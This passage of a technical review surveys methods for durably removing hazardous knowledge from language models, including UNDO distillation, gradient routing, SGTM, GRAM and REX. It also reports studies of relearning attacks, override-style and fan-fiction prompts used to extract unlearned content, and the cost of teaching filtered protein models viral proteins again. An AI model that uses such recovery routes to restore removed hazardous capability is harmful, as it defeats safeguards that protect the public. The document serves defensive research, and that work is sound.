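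The team then retrained all three on the removed skill for 500 steps. In the language setting this took about eight million tokens of Korean, less than 1 per cent of what the full model was originally trained on. They tried ten learning rates and reported the one that recovered the most of the skill. The imitator that had previously learned Korean relearned it much faster than the other two, while the one that had started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's pace. The same thing happened in arithmetic.

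The two imitators had the same size, teacher and training text, and differed only in their starting weights. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge a bound by behaviour. When an RMU model scores at chance on hazardous biology and then relearns it quickly, a defender can say that RMU is a crude imitation of ignorance and that a better one would last. Here the imitation was about as good as training can make it, and the skill still came back quickly. So even if a supplier could show that its model answers exactly like one that never studied virology, this would say very little about how hard the virology is to restore. (The match covered ordinary text. Hostile prompts might still have told the two imitators apart.)

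### Starting from random weights

The oracle has no practical use here, since a developer who had one would deploy it. The team therefore replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model, a method they call unlearn-and-distill. For the unlearning step, they tried RMU, gradient difference (the basic retain-minus-forget method) and maximum entropy, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible token on forget text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network of the same design, using the original mix of training text.

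The distilled students were much harder to retrain than their teachers in both settings, and in some cases they relearned nearly as slowly as the oracle.

The likely reason is that a student learns only from the teacher's outputs. If the teacher's circuits for Korean no longer affect those outputs, they produce no training signal, so training doesn't build them in a new network. It also doesn't remove them from a student that already has them, because they don't lower its score. If so, the benefit depends on starting the student from fresh weights, not on distillation alone. NVIDIA's headline classifier also learned from a teacher, but it was a pruned copy of that teacher and kept many of the original weights.

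### Damaging the weights instead of discarding them

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried a compromise called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs). It has three steps:

1. Unlearn the unwanted skill with a standard method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage every weight in the copy.
3. Distil the teacher into the damaged copy until the copy has recovered the wanted skills.

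The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind normally used to start a new network, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$, the mixing coefficient, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a weight is 0.50, the noise drawn for it is 0.20, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. At $\alpha=0$ the copy is undamaged, and with both settings at 1 it is an entirely new network.

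The mixing coefficient trades computing for durability. A larger $\alpha$ leaves less of the old network for an attacker to revive, but the copy then needs more distillation before it works again. The team measured durability as

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where each $P$ is a model's performance on the removed skill after relearning, and "filtered" means the oracle. A score of 0 is no better than unlearning alone, and 1 matches a model that never had the skill. In the language setting, durability rose roughly in line with the computing spent, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. In arithmetic, the damage made a meaningful difference only from about 0.55.

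The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and shrinking all the weights ($\beta=0$) could also work. Shrinking destroys no information, since anyone could multiply the weights back up before distillation begins. So the protection must come from the training that follows, which rebuilds the wanted skills from a weakened start and apparently overwrites much of the rest.

### What it costs

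At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

The saving in labels is the more impressive of the two. A developer who filters data has to decide whether to keep each document in the corpus, while unlearning needs only a small set of examples to forget and to retain. If that set is 0.01 per cent of a ten-trillion-token corpus, it contains a billion tokens.

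The compute saving is probably smaller than it sounds. The team counted training steps, but a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the compute needed for the same text. The developer has also already trained the original model, and ordinary unlearning would have added only a tiny fraction of the compute used for that training.

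Weaker settings require much less distillation. With $\alpha=0.6$, the copies recovered after distillation on about 35 per cent of the original text in the language setting and 20 per cent in arithmetic. At this value of $\alpha$, UNDO still resisted 500 steps of retraining better than two earlier methods designed to do so.

### Hazardous knowledge in a real model

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and tested it on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They attacked the models in seven ways, varying the training text, its format and the learning rate. UNDO made both RMU and maximum entropy harder to reverse on both subjects. But it lowered MMLU scores by about five points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability, so UNDO lacked the clear lead it had in the small models.

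The team had to use a mild setting, $\alpha=0.25$, because Gemma didn't recover from anything stronger.

| Mixing coefficient | MMLU after distillation (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, only 0.015 per cent of the two trillion used in Gemma's original training. If Gemma needed the same share of its corpus as the small models did at $\alpha=0.6$, it would need 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. Their explanation is plausible, and a large AI company could afford to test it. So far, the strong results come from models with at most 300 million weights and from skills that are unusually easy to tell apart.

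### What the method depends on

The teacher has to suppress the unwanted skill well and keep the others, because the student inherits its faults. In arithmetic, where multiplication and division were to be removed, the maximum-entropy teacher kept 80 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and got only 1.3 per cent of multiplication and division right. The RMU teacher's accuracy was 62 and 6.8 per cent respectively, and the unlearning was noticeably less durable in its student.

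A real subject such as biology is harder to hide than multiplication. Doshi and Stickland's unlearned Llama answered far more biology questions in Hindi than in English, and a student distilled on multilingual text could learn from such a leak. Even in English, Lee and colleagues found that unlearning with the standard WMDP texts often succeeded on the training documents but failed on the exam. They suspected that the models were distinguishing the documents to forget from those to retain by features other than their subject, so they had another language model rewrite all the texts as questions and answers in the same format.

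Half of the distillation text in the language setting was Korean, but the student didn't learn Korean because it was trained only to match the teacher, which gave almost every token the same probability on Korean text. Some distillation recipes also train the student to predict the actual next token, which would have taught it Korean.

Lee and colleagues point out that companies often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, so unlearning the large model first would take little extra work. This is a good argument only if the small model starts from random weights rather than from a pruned copy or an existing small model.

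### Distilling back into the same weights

Newer work has used distillation for unlearning in larger models, but without training a fresh network, the step that made the unlearning durable. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses the original model as the teacher, with an added instruction such as to answer as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. A copy of the model is then trained, without the instruction, to match the teacher's scores for the 1,000 most likely tokens at the start of each reply. For Harry Potter, the training material was only 100 questions about the books and 100 about other things, just over 2,000 tokens in all.

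On Llama 3.2 3B, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 40.0 to 6.0 per cent on 500 questions about the books, and its MMLU score did not change. A prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions raised the overlap only to 7.3 per cent, while the same prompt raised the teacher's overlap from 4.5 to 37.6 per cent. Moving the instruction into the weights therefore makes it much harder to override. But when Zhong and colleagues reworded the questions as academic research or fan fiction, the model revealed the answer in 35.6 per cent of attempts.

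All of these attacks work through prompts. DUET's student starts with every weight of the original model, like the imitator that relearned Korean so quickly, so I expect that a short course of retraining would restore its knowledge of the books.

One result points the other way. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used distillation to remove visual knowledge from models that handle images and text, and did test relearning. Retraining on a fifth of the forgotten data raised accuracy only from 29.3 to 30.6 per cent, although retraining on more data restored more of the accuracy.

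### Could the skill pass through unrelated text?

The unlearned teacher probably still has Korean somewhere in its weights, and the method relies on none of it reaching the student through the teacher's outputs on English text. Research on subliminal learning gives reason to doubt this. Alex Cloud, who also co-led the distillation study, reported with colleagues in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the numbers and fine-tune a student on them. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before fine-tuning.

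Skills can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the answers. The copy's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the teacher. In another experiment, the skill was predicting the outputs of a small random network, which the student could not do at all beforehand. The student learned part of this skill when trained on the teacher's probabilities, but only the answer format when trained on just the teacher's chosen words. Lee and colleagues trained their students on probabilities.

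However, these students all began as copies of the model the teacher came from. When Dubiński and colleagues used a student from a different family, it scored 9.5 per cent at counting letters, compared with 9.3 per cent for a control.

A shared starting point matters because of how training moves the weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse a toy case. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and a student learns only to match some unrelated extra outputs of the teacher on random noise. If both start from the same weights and take one small step each, the student's scores for a digit change by about

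$$\Delta z\approx-\eta\,\eta_T\,MM^\top g$$

Here $g$ is the direction that would increase the error on that digit, $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the sizes of the two steps, and $M$ describes how changes made for the extra outputs affect the digit scores. For any $g$, the product $g^\top MM^\top g$ equals $\lVert M^\top g\rVert^2$, which is never negative. To a first approximation, the student's step therefore can't increase its error on the digit, even though the student never sees a digit. With different starting weights, the two factors no longer match and the guarantee no longer holds. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the effect required shared starting weights.

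That would protect a student with fresh random weights, but not completely. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences for animals can pass between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. When students trained on number lists, the effect between differing models was usually tiny. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 points. When they differed in both starting weights and data order, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point. But when students trained on the teacher's probabilities, transfer was not consistently stronger between copies of the same model. Much of this transfer came through the small probabilities the teacher gave to animal words. A teacher that has unlearned Korean might similarly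 pass something on through the probabilities it assigns to Korean tokens in the middle of English text.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that it disappears when all the student's weights are trained, as in Lee's method. Tang and colleagues, however, observed it when they trained all the weights.

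The best evidence on Lee's students is how fast they relearned Korean. If they had inherited much hidden Korean, they would have relearned it clearly faster than the oracle, but the best students relearned it at close to the oracle's pace. A preference for cats is also far simpler to pass on than a language.

Still, this may be partly a matter of scale. In tests with probabilities, Tang and colleagues found that a student taken from the first 2,000 steps of its original training acquired almost nothing, while one taken at 4,000 steps did respond. Their models process about two million tokens per step, so 2,000 steps is about four billion tokens, roughly twice what Lee's language student saw in total. A commercial model distilled on trillions of tokens would spend nearly all of its training past that point. UNDO at a mild setting of $\alpha=0.25$ carries a more obvious risk, because the student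 starts from a shrunken copy of the teacher's weights. Anyone who repeats the experiment on a large model should therefore start the student from new random weights, generated with a different seed from the teacher's.

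## Models built with parts that can be removed

Unlearning, pruning and distillation all start from a finished model whose skills share the same weights. A developer could instead decide before training where in the model a skill will go. If all of the model's knowledge of virology is in a few designated neurons, deleting them should remove that knowledge and little else. Gururangan and colleagues took a similar approach in 2021, with one expert per subject. Newer methods keep a large shared network and control which of its weights each piece of text can change.

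### Choosing where a model learns something

When a network trains on a text, it makes its predictions and then works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues altered only the backward step. If $a$ is the output of a layer, their method replaces it with

$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $m$ is 1 for the designated neurons and 0 for the others, and $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but counts as a constant during training. The two terms add up to $a$, so the model's predictions don't change. But the text sends no correction back through the neurons where $m$ is 0. The developer can set a different $m$ for each text, or even for each word.

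The team tested this on a model with 28 million weights that writes children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to write stories about forests and trees. Such stories made up a fifth of the data. They added new neurons to some layers. On chosen words in the woodland stories, they weakened or reversed the updates to the original neurons, so that most of the learning happened in the new ones. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly retrained the rest of the model on other stories.

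Leaving woodland stories out of training gave the most durable removal when all of them were labelled. When only some were labelled, gradient routing worked better than leaving those out, but it also made the model worse at all other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

The advantage with missing labels is surprising, because unlabelled woodland stories can still change the original neurons. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to what they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features for forests in the new neurons. Because these neurons stay active for every text, they also help to predict unlabelled woodland stories, which leaves less error for the original neurons to correct. In another model, the team routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included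 Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

They also trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the designated neurons at first worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of hazard-related biology papers. The team trained the model on web text to repair it, then retrained it for 20 steps on two of the biology papers. Its final error was 0.03 above the original on web text and 0.18 above on the biology papers, where perplexity was therefore about 20 per cent higher. The difference is real but modest, and retraining on two papers is a very weak test of relearning.

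### Selective gradient masking

Gradient routing has some drawbacks. Blocking the correction at a neuron's output also stops it from reaching earlier layers, which disturbs the training of weights that should be learning. The weights that carry the neuron's output onwards can still learn from the text, and so can any layer where the developer doesn't use the mask. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM calculates the correction for every weight as usual, then sets it to zero for all weights outside the designated set.

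The treatment of a text depends on its label. Here the aim is to remove biology.

| Text | Weights in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the biology weights | General weights only |
| No reliable label | All | All |

The rule in the middle row trains the general weights to work without the biology weights, so deleting the biology weights at the end does less damage.

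In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They labelled the text with Wikipedia's own automatic classifier, which put 3.7 per cent of it under biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

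They converted each model's error into the amount of training an ordinary model would need to reach the same error. The table shows the percentage by which this amount falls short of the ordinary model's full training, so a high figure means a large loss of ability.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
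| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they trained for just as long but spent more of that time on general articles. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. This is useful because medical articles often contain some biology, all of which the weak filter leaves in and the strict filter removes along with the medicine. An ordinary model reaches SGTM's level of general ability with about 5 per cent less training.

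The removal was also durable. The team retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology error matched the ordinary model's. A model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles the internal signals for a subject, needed 13 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed 92 million, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the weakly filtered one (85 million). The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles, so restoring the subject to the SGTM model took about two-thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model was trained on.

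SGTM's resistance may come partly from the model being slightly worse in general. The team compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. The SGTM model at first relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one, and then at the same pace. They take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially. They measured only prediction error, because models this small do too poorly on exams such as WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, for the scores to mean much.

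### Missing and wrong labels

To control the labels exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They then hid the labels of some Spanish stories and measured how much the general weights learned from them. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model with 64 million weights saw 144 million tokens of Spanish without any masking. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage is therefore

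$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

A filtered model's leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent even with 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. It is unknown whether leakage keeps falling in models a thousand times larger.

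The team also found direct evidence of absorption. Without any masking, Spanish text changed the Spanish weights much more, relative to their size, than English text did. English text changed the general weights more than Spanish text did, but by a much smaller margin.

A real classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the team also labelled some English stories as Spanish. SGTM removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did at almost every combination of error rates, except when the classifier caught every Spanish story. Its lead was greatest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent of them. SGTM usually left the model worse at English than filtering did, and the gap was widest when the classifier was accurate. Filtering is therefore probably the better choice for a developer with excellent labels.

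SGTM has another weakness for a company that wants to sell two versions of a model, one with biology and one without. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model was so bad at biology that an ordinary model could match its error with 85 per cent less training. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights improved the full version, lowering that figure to 30 per cent. But it also lowered the figure after deletion from 99 per cent to 88, which means the removal was less thorough.

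### GRAM: one core and several modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tackled the problem of selling several versions directly. Their July 2026 method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, gives each layer a large core block of neurons and a small extra block for each restricted domain. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

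where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if not. The core is always on. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router that chooses for each token. During training the label of the text decides which modules are on, and afterwards the company decides.

The largest detailed experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. In the description of training that follows, "core" includes everything outside the modules, such as the attention layers.

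| Text in the batch | How often | Switched on | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% of general batches | Core | Core |
| General | 20% of general batches | Core and a random module | Both |
| Virology | Half of virology batches | Core and virology module | Virology module |
| Virology | Half of virology batches | Core and virology module | Both |

Switching on a random module during general training trains the core to work with or without modules. When the team trained a smaller model without this step, its general ability was clearly worse with a module on than with all of them off.

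Letting virology text update the core partly defeats the purpose of making that knowledge removable. In tests on stories, the team varied the share of restricted batches that updated the core from none to all. As that share rose, the model got better at the topics it was meant to keep, but also at those it was meant to lose. The developer has to balance the model's performance against keeping restricted knowledge out of the core, and for the 800-million-weight model the team chose a point in the middle.

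### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model of similar size on all the data and record how its error in a domain falls over time. They then fit the curve

$$L(s)=A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Running the curve backwards gives $L^{-1}(\ell)$, the number of steps the ordinary model needs to reach an error of $\ell$. The compute ratio of another model is

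$$\text{CR}=\frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $s_0$ is 0, and the ordinary model finishes its 10,000 steps with an error of 2.50 on virology papers. At step 6,000, its error on the curve is $2.50\times0.6^{-0.1}$, or 2.63. A GRAM model with an error of 2.63 after losing its virology module therefore has a compute ratio of 0.6, meaning it predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training.

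That doesn't mean it still has 60 per cent of its virology, because much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which the core can predict without knowing anything about viruses. A ratio is most informative when compared with that of a model that never saw the domain. SGTM's percentages are based on a similar idea, but Shilov's team based the conversion on separately trained models of four sizes, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

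### Stories and restricted subjects

GRAM's first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four topics had their own modules, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. The team compared GRAM with five filtered models, one with none of the four topics and four with only one each. The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the team retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

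| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum-entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column, while a little retraining undid nearly all of the unlearning. The removed topics still score 0.77 because a model that can tell a children's story can predict most of a story about aliens. In one prompt, a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with the boy finding tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

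The model with 800 million weights learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and only 40 million from each restricted domain. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on the domains it kept and on the domains it removed. Switching on several modules at once didn't make any of them worse. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a university lab could get a model with the virology and nuclear physics modules while the public gets one with neither.

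Each filtered model needs its own training run, so producing the five versions in the comparison by filtering takes five times as much computing as training GRAM. The saving grows with the number of versions, but a company that wants only one saves nothing, because filtering once takes no more computing than training GRAM once.

The LoRA add-ons in the table are a simpler alternative to GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a core model without any restricted text, then trained one add-on for each domain. This took as much compute as GRAM and worked about as well in most of the tests on realistic data. It worked less well when several add-ons were on together, and the researchers suspect it would do poorly with larger amounts of restricted text. But for a single restricted domain with good labels, there seems to be no strong reason to prefer GRAM.

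The results change when labels are poor. The team trained models with 400 million weights after hiding half of the labels. With every module off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted domains, against 0.85 for filtering and the add-ons, which both had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. This result required much smaller modules and a slightly smaller core, so a developer would need some idea of the label quality before choosing a design.

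### Larger models and a fixed relearning budget

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, while general ability held up. This is probably because a small model spends most of its training learning how language works, which helps it with every subject. A larger one goes on to learn facts about viruses, which it can't get from general text.

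This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on a commercial model. However, the team ran each of the two largest sizes only once. They also changed a detail of the training procedure at 5 billion weights, which made GRAM's score on the kept domain higher than intended.

Resistance to relearning improved with model size, but this trend needs more careful interpretation because the test also became relatively weaker. At every size, the team retrained the models on the same 512 passages from each removed domain, about half a million tokens. That is about a fifth of the virology text that the smallest ordinary model trained on, but only about a fifth of one per cent of what the largest one did. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this and say the amount of retraining text represents a limited attacker.

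Still, 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, is a small amount of training text. Shilov's team needed 92 million tokens, about 175 times as much, to bring back biology in their Wikipedia model, and someone who wants virology can download many more papers than 512 passages' worth. Roland's team expects that an attacker with much more text or computing could partly recover a subject even from filtered models. The GRAM experiments support the claim that deleting a module keeps a subject out for about as long as never having trained on it, when the attacker has half a million tokens. They don't show how long that is when the attacker has a hundred million.

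The team measured prediction error but never tested whether a model could answer questions or carry out a task. They also did no instruction training, which every commercial model goes through and which might make the core and modules less distinct. The three studies share some authors, including Alex Cloud, so independent replication would be valuable.

### REX: moving knowledge in a finished model

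SGTM and GRAM require training from scratch, so a company can't apply them to a model it already has. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed REX, which adds new experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model, tries to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then deletes them. Experts that specialise without being trained to rarely contain all of a model's knowledge of a subject, so REX has to separate the hazardous knowledge itself.

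REX first counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two counts to make eight new experts, and it weakens the originals. For biology in Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights and 256 experts per layer, it weakens them by half.

Then the model trains on both kinds of text. General text can use and update only the original experts, so they learn to work without the new ones. Hazardous text can update only the new experts. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. In the three models the team studied, the new experts' share of the total expert weight for biology text rose from between 17 and 27 per cent to between 65 and 76 per cent by the end of training.

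In Qwen3.5, the team set the new biology experts' learning rate to zero, so they were essentially copies that never changed. The team did the "moving" by weakening the original experts, retraining them on general text and redirecting the router.

Deleting the new experts doesn't remove enough, so REX finishes with a light round of RMU on some of what remains. The table shows Qwen3.5's scores, in per cent, as it goes through the process.

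| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After training, new experts in place | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| RMU cleanup after deletion | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Cleaned model with new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

Jin and colleagues report as their main result for this model that deletion lowers the biology score by 48.4 points and MMLU by less than 3. Those figures compare the last two rows. Compared with the original model, MMLU fell by 5.2 points, and more than half of that loss was in biology and health subjects.

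The third row, measured after the deletion and before the cleanup, matters more for bounding a model. The model still scored 62.9 per cent on hazardous biology, or about two-thirds of the original's knowledge after the usual correction for guessing. The share was also about two-thirds in Intern-S2 and over four-fifths in Gemma 4, so most of the measured knowledge was still available without the new experts. Applying the same RMU treatment to the original Qwen3.5, which had no new experts, lowered its score to 41.6 per cent.

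Jin and colleagues argue that the last row shows the knowledge is in the new experts, since adding them back raises the score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. The result does show that the company can keep a full version for approved users. But before the cleanup, the model could already answer many of these questions without the new experts. The cleanup scrambles signals in the experts of a few early layers, and putting the new experts back may raise the score just by letting biology text bypass the scrambling.

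### Ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate relearning

REX held up much better than the alternatives when the team fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers. The result depended on when the team deleted the new experts.

| Model | WMDP biology before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU, the lowest-scoring usable rival at the start | 44.1 | 78.3 |
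| REX, new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| REX, new experts deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4 | 42.8 |

The last row is the version the company would release. After the cleanup, the company puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the whole model, and then deletes the experts again, along with whatever they have learned about biology. For releasing a model, this works substantially better than unlearning alone.

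Someone who downloads the released model has no new experts to put back, and the third row is the closest test of that. The score there rose to 63.0 per cent, almost what it had been before the cleanup. Intern-S2 also recovered, to 64.6 per cent, compared with 64.3 before its cleanup, but Gemma 4 recovered only partly. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup in two of the three models, leaving only the effect of the deletion. The team didn't report fine-tuning the released version a second time, as a customer might.

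The model regained its biology score even though the team had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data. Jin and colleagues report no test of relearning from biology or cybersecurity text. Because so much knowledge remained after deletion, training on such text would probably quickly restore much of what was lost. REX therefore can't yet support the claim that nobody can easily make the model do the task.

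### Deleting the core instead

All of these methods remove a small part of the model and keep a large general part. A hospital that wants a model only for discharge notes needs to do the reverse, keeping the medical module and deleting the general core. GRAM can't do this as it stands, because a module only adds a correction to the core's output and never trains with the core switched off. The core also includes the attention layers and the weights that turn words into numbers, so a module alone couldn't process text.

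The older design with one expert per subject comes closer, because each expert works without the others, though they all share the attention layers. Roland and colleagues tried it on the children's stories, and it did very badly, with compute ratios of 0.18 on kept topics and 0.25 on general stories. Run alone, the expert for alien encounters wrote about an alien, but in broken sentences. The team blames the lack of a core, which means each expert has to learn basic English from its own small share of the text. That can't fully explain the poor result on general stories, because their expert had 44 of the 48 topics to learn from. That expert may also have been too small, since all the experts were the same size.

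A workable design would probably need a much smaller core that holds only language and basic reasoning, with general knowledge divided among removable modules for medicine, history, law, chemistry and so on. The developer would delete every module except the medical one. GRAM's tests with up to 20 story topics suggest that a model can handle that many modules, but 80 per cent of the training text in those tests still went to a permanent core.

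Labelling would be a much bigger problem here, because nearly all of the text would need a subject label, whereas only 1 per cent of the text in the 800-million-weight experiment belonged to a restricted domain. Absorption might help with the unlabelled text, but nobody has tested it when almost everything is meant to be removable. The small core would also have to contain little knowledge. It would learn a good deal of history if half of the history batches could update it, as half of the virology batches could in GRAM, but if none could, it might lack some general skill needed for medical notes.

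A first experiment with REX would take less compute. Qwen3.5 uses eight routed experts for each token, and REX adds eight to each layer, so a researcher could delete all 256 originals and run the model on the new ones alone. Jin and colleagues tested only the reverse, deleting the new experts and keeping the originals. The originals still supplied a quarter or more of the expert weight for biology text, so the model would need retraining on biology after they were deleted. It would also keep its general attention layers and shared expert, and a relearning test on law or history would then show how much general knowledge those parts still hold.

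## Models trained without a domain, and the cost of teaching it back

SGTM and GRAM both compare their removable parts with models trained from the start on data filtered to exclude the domain. Such a model has little hidden knowledge to uncover, so the amount of retraining it needs to gain the missing ability is a useful benchmark for every other way of removing a capability. Several teams have measured this amount and found that it is small.

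### Protein models that never saw a virus

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, gives the most direct measure of what it takes to teach a model a domain that was left out of its training. The models in the study read proteins instead of sentences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model sees a protein with some letters hidden and learns to fill them in.

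Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and some already filter the training data. Evo 2's training data, for example, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, because its developers worry that a model that handles viruses well could help someone design a dangerous one.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. They trained one version of each model on the whole collection of nearly 50 million proteins, and another without viral proteins or their close relatives from other organisms, which together made up 4.8 per cent of the collection. They also trained a version that left out only the viral proteins (0.9 per cent).

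On non-viral proteins, the filtered models filled in hidden letters about as well as the unfiltered ones at every size. On viral proteins they did worse, and the gap grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. The team also compared the models' predictions of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 in models trained on no viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.23 either way.

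The damage was uneven across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 per cent of the decline in the largest model's ability to fill in letters. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation prediction had got worse. Mutation prediction barely changed for the influenza family. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so they had the most performance to lose there.

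### Less than 80 dollars

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table covers the models that were also trained without the close relatives. Higher perplexity means worse prediction, and the recovery figures are for the group of viral proteins on which the models recovered most slowly. The token counts and smaller dollar amounts are calculated from the compute and prices reported in the study.

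| Weights | Rise in perplexity on viral proteins (%) | Tokens to recover (millions) | Share of original training (%) | Computing cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1 | under 131 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 35 million | 2 | under 131 | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 9 | 262–393 | 0.08–0.12 | 1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 17 | 918–1,049 | 0.29–0.33 | 14–15 |
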